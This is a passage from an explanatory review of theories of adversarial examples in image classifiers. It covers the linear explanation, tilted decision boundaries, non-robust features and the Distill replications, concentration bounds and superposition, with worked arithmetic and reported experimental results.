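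Owotogbe and colleagues also estimated that half of such tools become inactive within about 3.4 years of their first change, and that about 30% are still active after five years. These estimates are rough because they are based on only 27 tools, excluding the archived one. They also depend on the 180-day rule, which counts a finished tool that needs no changes as inactive.

Inactive code may still work well, as Owotogbe and colleagues point out. Foolbox is inactive, yet its attacks often ranked near the top in *AttackBench*, while ART is active and its Auto-PGD was among the worst performers on CIFAR-10 under that benchmark's limit. AutoAttack's stability is partly an advantage, because robust accuracies from different years are comparable only if the attacks stay the same. But a later version of PyTorch, the framework it runs on, may stop supporting something it needs, as happened to VeriGauge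 with TensorFlow. Owotogbe and colleagues therefore recommend recording the exact version of the tool and the software it ran on for each robustness test, as well as the tool's name.

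## Why adversarial examples exist: the early explanations and how they were tested

Some of the failed defences were based on a theory of why these errors occur. Thermometer encoding, for instance, was designed on the belief that networks make them because they behave too linearly. Researchers had proposed several such theories by 2019, and most can explain why an attack works on one network. Transfer, where the same attack also fools a second network, is a harder test, because we would not expect an error caused by a quirk of one network to appear in another trained separately.

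### Rare, scattered pockets

Szegedy and colleagues found that their networks labelled new images well, yet almost every image had a misclassified image close to it. To explain this apparent contradiction, they suggested that adversarial examples are extremely rare but so densely scattered that one lies near almost every image. Similarly, a real number picked at random is almost never a fraction, but there are fractions arbitrarily close to it. Szegedy and colleagues also described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" and said they did not know how often these occur.

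In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) described a classifier of this kind for telling positive numbers from negative ones. It gets every irrational number right and every rational number wrong. It would score 100% on random test numbers, although each has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it. The idea is therefore coherent, but nobody had explained why training would give a network such a strange rule.

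A 2013 measurement fits the claim that adversarial examples are rare. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, made digits almost unreadable but left accuracy at 51%, while adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

Szegedy and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could stretch the difference between two inputs. The limits for its eight main layers ranged from 2.75 to 11, and multiplied together they would allow a small change to grow up to about 790,000-fold. These high limits do not prove that adversarial examples exist, although low ones would have ruled them out. The researchers acknowledged that the calculation also does not explain transfer.

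The transfer experiment in "Intriguing properties of neural networks" is evidence against the paper's own suggestion that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets of the input space. When the researchers enlarged the change to each image without altering its direction, every image still fooled the network it was made for. If the pockets were tiny, many of the enlarged changes should have overshot them.

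Goodfellow and colleagues made the same point by following one image of a 4 along the FGSM direction. As they increased ε, the network's logits changed almost linearly, and the wrong labels stayed the same over wide ranges of ε. They concluded that adversarial examples fill broad, continuous regions. Their plot covers only one image and one network, but FGSM's frequent success supports the conclusion more generally, because a single step of fixed size would be unlikely to land in these regions so often if they were tiny.

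The theory also predicts transfer poorly. Pockets at precise positions should depend on the details of each network, so adversarial examples should fool a second network no more often than random noise does. Even in 2013, they fooled second networks more often than noise did, and far more often when the changes were larger. Adversarial directions are rare among all possible directions, but the examples along them are not isolated points.

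### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues started from the precision of a digital image. If a file stores 256 brightness levels, a change smaller than one level carries no information, so a sensible classifier should ignore it. A linear classifier cannot always do so. It multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so a change d affects its score as follows:

w · (x + d) = w · x + w · d

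Suppose the attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. The second term is largest when every pixel moves in the direction of its weight's sign, which gives

d = ε · sign(w), and w · d = ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n

where n is the number of pixels and m is the average size of a weight. The limit on each pixel does not depend on n, but the total effect is proportional to it.

An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If every weight has a size of 0.05 and ε is 0.25, each pixel contributes 0.0125 and the score shifts by 784 × 0.0125 = 9.8. If the attacker instead picks the sign of each change at random, most of the contributions cancel. Their average is zero and their standard deviation is

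0.0125 × √784 = 0.35

The aligned change is 28 times as large as the change from random noise. In general the ratio is √n for an image with n pixel values, so the gap between random noise and a deliberate attack widens as images gain pixels.

For a linear model, this argument proves that tests with random noise reveal little about the worst change within an L-infinity budget. It does not prove that the label will change, since an image with a score of 12 would still be on the correct side of the boundary after losing 9.8. It also does not show that a person would overlook the change to the image.

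### Whether deep networks are linear enough

Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized, but did not prove, that the argument extends to deep networks. They based this on how the networks are designed. Many use units whose output is a straight line over long stretches, because such networks are easier to train. Designers tune sigmoid networks, whose units have curved responses, to stay mostly in the nearly straight part of the curve. The main evidence was the success of FGSM, which assumes that the loss is roughly linear.

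The researchers also tested a much less linear model, a radial basis function (RBF) network. Each of its units responds strongly only to inputs near one point, so the network's confidence is low on inputs far from its training data. With ε = 0.25, it misclassified 55.4% of FGSM examples, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. This counts as resistance only if low-confidence answers can be discarded. The network also generalised poorly, and every deeper variant with enough curvature to resist attacks had a high error rate on its training images.

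A related test used images of pure noise, which a classifier should not recognise as anything. An ordinary maxout network gave some digit a probability above 50% for 98.35% of the images. A linear classifier did so for 59.8%, and the RBF network for none. This fits the linear explanation, because a linear score grows more extreme as an input moves away from the training data.

Two rival explanations fared worse. The first was that a network trained to model what digits look like, and not just to tell them apart, could detect unnatural inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues tested such a network with a clean error rate of 0.88%, and it misclassified 97.5% of FGSM examples. The second was that adversarial examples come from the quirks of individual networks, which averaging several networks would remove. A group of twelve networks, each started from different random weights, misclassified 91.1%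 of examples made against the whole group and 87.9% of those made against just one member, which is also a strong transfer result.

Later attacks showed that the linear explanation is incomplete. If the loss were linear throughout the perturbation budget, its gradient would point the same way everywhere, and PGD would end at the same point as FGSM. But when Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on one-step examples, many small steps fooled it far more often than one large step did. The network was still easy to fool even though its loss curved sharply around the images.

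*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) adds that classifiers designed to be less linear have not turned out more robust. The clearest case is thermometer encoding, which failed completely without adversarial training. Linearity explains why a one-step attack works so well on ordinary networks, but reducing it does not eliminate adversarial examples.

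The linear explanation predicts that adversarial examples will transfer between networks. If deep networks all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data, they should share adversarial directions and agree on the wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with examples that fooled a maxout network. When a linear classifier also misclassified an example, it chose the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. For an RBF network, the figure was 54.3% of the examples it also misclassified.

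Two classifiers choosing at random among the nine wrong digits would agree about 11% of the time, so both figures are high. But the agreement could also have causes other than linearity. Some digits look alike, so any two classifiers are likely to confuse a 4 with a 9 more often than with a 0. Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that their account fits a significant share of the shared mistakes. The evidence for agreement is weaker on ImageNet, where targeted examples that Liu and colleagues made on one network rarely caused another to predict the attacker's chosen label.

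### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin objected to the argument about dimensions. The attacker's effect on the score grows in proportion to the number of pixels, but so does the original score w · x if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. The ratio between the two therefore stays the same.

To test whether images with more pixels are easier to attack, researchers enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the digits required an L2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly, that is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the large images were no easier to attack despite having more than fifty times as many pixels.

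The experiment disproves the idea that high dimension alone makes the problem worse. The earlier calculation still holds, because random noise cancels out more thoroughly in a larger image. Dimension explains why deliberate changes do so much more damage than random ones, but not why the deliberate changes can be so small.

Tanay and Griffin then built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Every image was 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the left half and weigh every pixel on the right equally. To change its answer, an attacker must shift the right half past mid-grey, which a person would see as a change of class. Linear behaviour is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples.

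They also questioned whether the MNIST evidence was relevant. Fooling a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s takes a visible change that looks roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7, whereas the changes that fool a deep ImageNet network are invisible and look like noise. They thought the linear classifier's behavior could not explain the deep network's.

Their alternative starts from the fact that real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Training data constrain the decision boundary along the directions where images vary a lot, but only weakly along the others. The boundary can therefore tilt until it runs very close to the images without changing how the model classifies them.

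Take an invented case with two measurements. The first is about +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The second is close to zero for both, with a standard deviation of 0.001. A classifier that uses only the first measurement puts its boundary at a distance of 1 from a typical image. Now suppose training produces the rule

first + 100 × second > 0

The added term has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the rule labels nearly every image as before. But lowering the second measurement by just over 0.01 now changes the label of a typical image. The boundary is a hundred times closer, and measuring accuracy on ordinary images would not reveal this.

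Tanay and Griffin measured the strength of adversarial examples by the angle between a classifier's weights and those of a simple classifier that assigns each image to the class whose average image is closer. In their calculation with two directions, one with a millionth of the variance of the other, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees along the low-variance direction changed only 0.2% of the labels.

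They argued that overfitting causes the tilt. In a second version of the black-and-white problem, they replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. A classifier that allowed some errors on these images tilted by only 3% of a right angle. One forced to fit every training image tilted by 97% of a right angle, and an almost invisible change with no recognisable pattern could fool it. On the MNIST 3s and 7s, weaker regularisation increased the tilt from 5% to 92% of a right angle, while test accuracy was best at an intermediate level of regularisation.

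Regularisation did not reliably prevent adversarial examples, even in linear models. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled the data before training so that every principal component had the same variance, the classifier relied almost entirely on components that had hardly varied in the original data. An attacker could fool it with a change of about 10⁻¹⁸, far smaller than an image file can store. The same nearly constant components had made Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector look so effective on MNIST.

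Tanay and Griffin only hypothesised that deep networks overfit by tilting, and said they did not know how to regularise such networks effectively. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea with the conjecture that adversarial training works by removing the tilt along directions of low variance. That would explain why the changes needed to fool adversarially trained networks look more like parts of real images.

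If overfitting causes the tilt, the tilt should depend on the particular training images. Networks trained on separate data should then tilt in different directions, and adversarial examples should transfer poorly between them. Transfer was poor in 2013, when the changes to the images were as small as possible, but larger changes later transferred well between networks trained on separate sets of digits, which overfitting alone does not explain.

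### Patterns that predict the label but that people do not see

Ilyas and colleagues proposed that many adversarial examples arise from patterns in the data that do predict the label. Training rewards a network for using any such pattern. Some are too faint or too strange for people to notice, and a small change to the image can reverse them.

For two classes, let the label y be +1 or −1. A feature f is any number computed from the image, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

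E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true after the attacker has made the worst change within the budget:

E[ min y · f(x + d) over all allowed d ] > 0

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. If y · f(x) averages 0.3 and an attacker can lower it by 1, the average becomes −0.7, and the feature then points to the wrong class.

An invented example shows why a well-trained classifier would rely on such a feature. Let the first measurement average +1 or −1, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1. Let the second average +0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If both are normally distributed and independent, the most accurate classifier weights each by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40:

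score = first + 40 × second

A typical image of the positive class has measurements of 1 and 0.1 and a score of 5. If an attacker lowers the second measurement by 0.15, the score falls to −1 and the label changes. The classifier is vulnerable because it has learned the data correctly, and dropping the second measurement would raise its error rate on ordinary images from about 1% to 16%. Ilyas and colleagues analyse the general problem and prove that, for a given total variance, the vulnerability is smallest when the data vary equally in every direction.

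This boundary is tilted along a direction of low variance, as in Tanay and Griffin's account, but here the tilt improves accuracy on new data. They allowed for this but guessed that the tilt in deep networks came from overfitting. We can therefore distinguish the two explanations by testing whether adversarial changes contain anything that helps classify new images.

### Training a network on the wrong labels

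Ilyas and colleagues put that question to the test in five steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. For each training image, choose a target class t.
3. Use PGD to change the image slightly so that the network labels it t. The L2 budget was 0.5 for CIFAR-10.
4. Save the altered image with the label t and throw away the correct label.
5. Train a new network on these images alone, then test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

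The new training set looks mislabeled to a person, since a picture that plainly shows a dog might have the label "cat". If the changes only exploited flaws in the first network, a second network should learn nothing useful from them.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets in two ways. In the random scheme, each image got a target drawn at random. In the shifted scheme, every image in a class got the next class as its target, so the whole class had the same wrong label. They also ran both schemes on a simplified ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dogs and birds, using an L2 budget of 3. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images.

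| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, shifted targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new networks did far better on CIFAR-10 than the 10% expected from guessing, even though none of their training images had the label a person would give it, except where a random target happened to match. On a separately collected set of CIFAR-10 test images, their accuracy was 55% for random targets and 44% for shifted ones.

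The shifted scheme gives stronger evidence despite its lower figures, because visible features can help a little under the random scheme. Suppose a visible feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can move it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature is unrelated to the label until the attack moves it by 0.1 towards the target in every image. It then correlates weakly with the label, in the same direction as in ordinary images. Under the shifted scheme, a cat labelled "dog" still has a value of at least 0.9, so the feature is strongly associated with the wrong label, and a network that relies on it should fail on the ordinary test images.

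To find out which kind of feature the networks relied on more, Ilyas and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 network from the shifted scheme against both correct and shifted labels. Its predictions matched the correct labels 43.7% of the time and the shifted labels, which the visible features would suggest, 16.2% of the time. When they made the altered images with an adversarially trained network instead, the figures were 5.8% and 65.5%. Small changes that target a robust network seem to add few predictive features that people can't see, so the new network learned from the visible ones.

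They then tried the reverse, removing the hidden patterns from the data. For each training image, they took a different image at random and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network had nearly the same internal features for both. They gave the adjusted image the training image's label, then trained a new network on the adjusted images without any adversarial examples. As a control, they repeated the procedure using features from a network trained without adversarial examples. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy at two L2 budgets.

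| Training images | Method | No attack | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Rebuilt from an ordinary network's features | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Rebuilt from a robust network's features | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

The third row shows that ordinary training can produce a partly robust network if only the data is changed. Much of the robustness is still lost: the network whose features were copied kept 70.9% accuracy at the larger budget. Up to 2,500 steps of PGD and an attack with the C&W loss lowered the accuracy at the smaller budget by no more than two points.

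### The feature account of transfer

Two networks that learn from the same kind of data should pick up many of the same hidden patterns, even if they never see the same images. Ilyas and colleagues therefore expected adversarial examples to transfer between them. They also predicted that the types of network that learned most from images altered using a ResNet-50 would be fooled most often by that network's adversarial examples. They trained five types of network on such images, made under the shifted scheme, and the results matched this prediction, including for targeted attacks.

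Five types are a small sample, and a general similarity to ResNet-50 could produce both results. The low targeted transfer rates that Liu and colleagues found on ImageNet also fit this account poorly, because other networks should respond to a change that adds real evidence for the target class. Perhaps most of each change is specific to the network it was made for, and only a small part is evidence that works on other networks. A new network could still learn from that small part because it appears in tens of thousands of training images.

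### Replications and counterexamples

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the work, with replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that the commenters reproduced many of the experiments and that no attempt failed. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both sceptical at first, each wrote their own version of the relabelling experiment. Goh reproduced both schemes under the L2 norm, and Nakkiran reproduced the shifted scheme under both L2 and L-infinity. Nakkiran found that the effect was easy to obtain and persisted through many changes of settings.

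He also trained networks on the published robust images and found that the networks were noticeably robust. This is a weaker check than his relabelling test, because he used the original team's data instead of rebuilding it.

The commenters disagreed more about what the results meant. Goh found that visible features contributed a little to the results under the random scheme, but saw no evidence of an effect under the shifted scheme. In a separate comment, he pointed out that the formal definition is too loose, because a feature can count as useful but non-robust merely by mixing a robust, useful part with a fragile, useless one. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agreed, but replied that such mixtures could not explain the results under the shifted scheme, because the attack would flip only the useless part, and a network trained on the result would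 learn to attach the useful part to the wrong label.

Nakkiran's counterexamples were a more serious challenge to a literal reading of the original title. He constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them did not learn to classify ordinary images. He also built an artificial dataset of squares with no non-robust features. Networks trained on it still became vulnerable to adversarial examples if some labels were wrong and the networks overfitted.

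Engstrom and colleagues replied that fixing the bugs would not be enough to remove all vulnerability, because some of it comes from features that help the network classify correctly. They said they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that the dataset is their only cause. They also took Nakkiran's first result as support for their account of transfer, since his examples did not transfer and a new network learned nothing from them.

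Eric Wallace questioned whether the relabelling result had much to do with adversarial examples. He trained networks only on images that another model had misclassified, using that model's wrong labels, and they did better than chance on ordinary test images. A network could also learn to recognise digits from pictures of clothing labelled by a digit classifier. Perhaps training on a model's labels simply copies its behaviour into the new network.

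Engstrom and colleagues accepted part of this. A model might associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse on grass "frog", and a new network could learn the same association from that mistake. They said this copying of features was exactly what they had proposed. They argued that if the first model's features didn't help classify new images, the new network would do badly on those images too. This reply is convincing but limited. The experiments show that the first network used some signal that works on ordinary test images and that adversarial changes contain it. They don't show whether any good learner would find that signal in the data or whether it only suits networks trained in a particular way.

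*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary training on labels with methods that learn from images without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. Non-robust features that were useful with labels were of little use to these other methods, while robust features carried over much better. Li and colleagues therefore described non-robust features as shortcuts specific to one way of training. On this view, adversarial examples should still transfer between ordinary classifiers, because they share a training method, but transfer should be weaker across methods. The finding narrows the 2019 claim but doesn't contradict the relabelling experiment, which used only ordinary training.

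### Whether some vulnerability is unavoidable

Theorists have also studied whether any classifier could be free of adversarial examples. Several proofs rely on concentration of measure in high-dimensional spaces, which means that if a region holds even a modest share of the data, almost all the rest lies close to it.

The simplest case assumes that each of the n measurements varies independently, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1. Let p be the share of inputs that a classifier gets wrong. A known theorem about the normal distribution then gives

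share of inputs within L2 distance r of an error ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) + r )

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If the classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, Φ⁻¹(p) is −2.33, so at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of an error and at least 99% lie within 4.66. These distances are short, since two random inputs with 784 measurements are typically about 40 apart. The distances grow only slowly as accuracy improves. With one error in a million, half of the inputs could still be within 4.75 of an error.

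The result holds for every classifier, however it was trained, but it depends heavily on the assumptions. Real images are not independent noise, because neighbouring pixels have similar values and photographs vary far more in some directions than in others. The bound also requires the classifier to make some errors on clean inputs, and it limits robustness only at the distances it gives, so classifiers may still be robust to smaller perturbations.

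Ilyas and colleagues accept that such barriers might exist for real datasets, but argue that they cannot fully explain adversarial examples in practice, because researchers can train fairly robust networks. In the CIFAR-10 results above, accuracy at a budget of 0.5 was 0% after ordinary training and 70.9% after adversarial training. A limit that applies to every classifier cannot explain this difference. It also does not predict transfer, since each classifier could make its unavoidable errors on different inputs.

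In other theories, robust classifiers exist but are hard to learn. As Ilyas and colleagues describe it, Schmidt and colleagues propose a model in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning a robust one takes a number of examples that grows with √d, where d is the number of dimensions. Extra data helps adversarial training, which fits this prediction. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn describe problems in which a robust classifier exists but finding it would take too much computation. In their construction, each input contains a faint signal that reveals the correct label. Any network that learned to read the signal would share the same weakness, so under this theory we would expect adversarial examples to transfer between networks.

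### Accounts from 2025 and 2026

Superposition, an idea from research on how networks represent information, may be another cause of adversarial examples. A layer with 400 units has only 400 independent directions, but it may need to represent 1,000 features. It can represent them all if their directions overlap slightly, but the overlap causes interference, so a change in one feature also slightly changes the measured values of the others.

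An attacker can add up this interference in the same way as small pixel changes. In 400 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√400, or 0.05. Suppose the attacker changes each of the 999 other features by only 0.02, always with the sign that raises the network's reading of the feature under attack. The reading rises by

999 × 0.05 × 0.02 ≈ 1.0

That may be as much as if the feature were fully present in the image. This argument applies Goodfellow and colleagues' arithmetic inside the network instead of to the pixels.

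*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argues that superposition may be a major cause of adversarial examples, or even the main one. It reports that reducing superposition in small artificial models made them more robust, and that adversarial training reduced superposition both in those models and in a real image network. The experiments on artificial models come closer to showing cause and effect, because adversarial training changes many things at once in the image network. If superposition is the cause, adversarial examples should transfer between networks that pack their features in similar ways, as networks with similar data and training might well do. The feature account predicts much the same, so ordinary transfer rates cannot distinguish the two explanations.

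*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that the 2019 theory leaves out adversarial examples that do not directly use non-robust features. It classes these separately as "adversarial bugs." In a bug, the perturbation moves the input across the decision boundary without adding or removing any feature of the data. Nakkiran's non-transferable examples suggest that such bugs would rarely fool a second network. If so, an attack that produces both bugs and examples that use non-robust features would transfer only some of the time, at a rate that depends on the mix as well as the perturbation budget.
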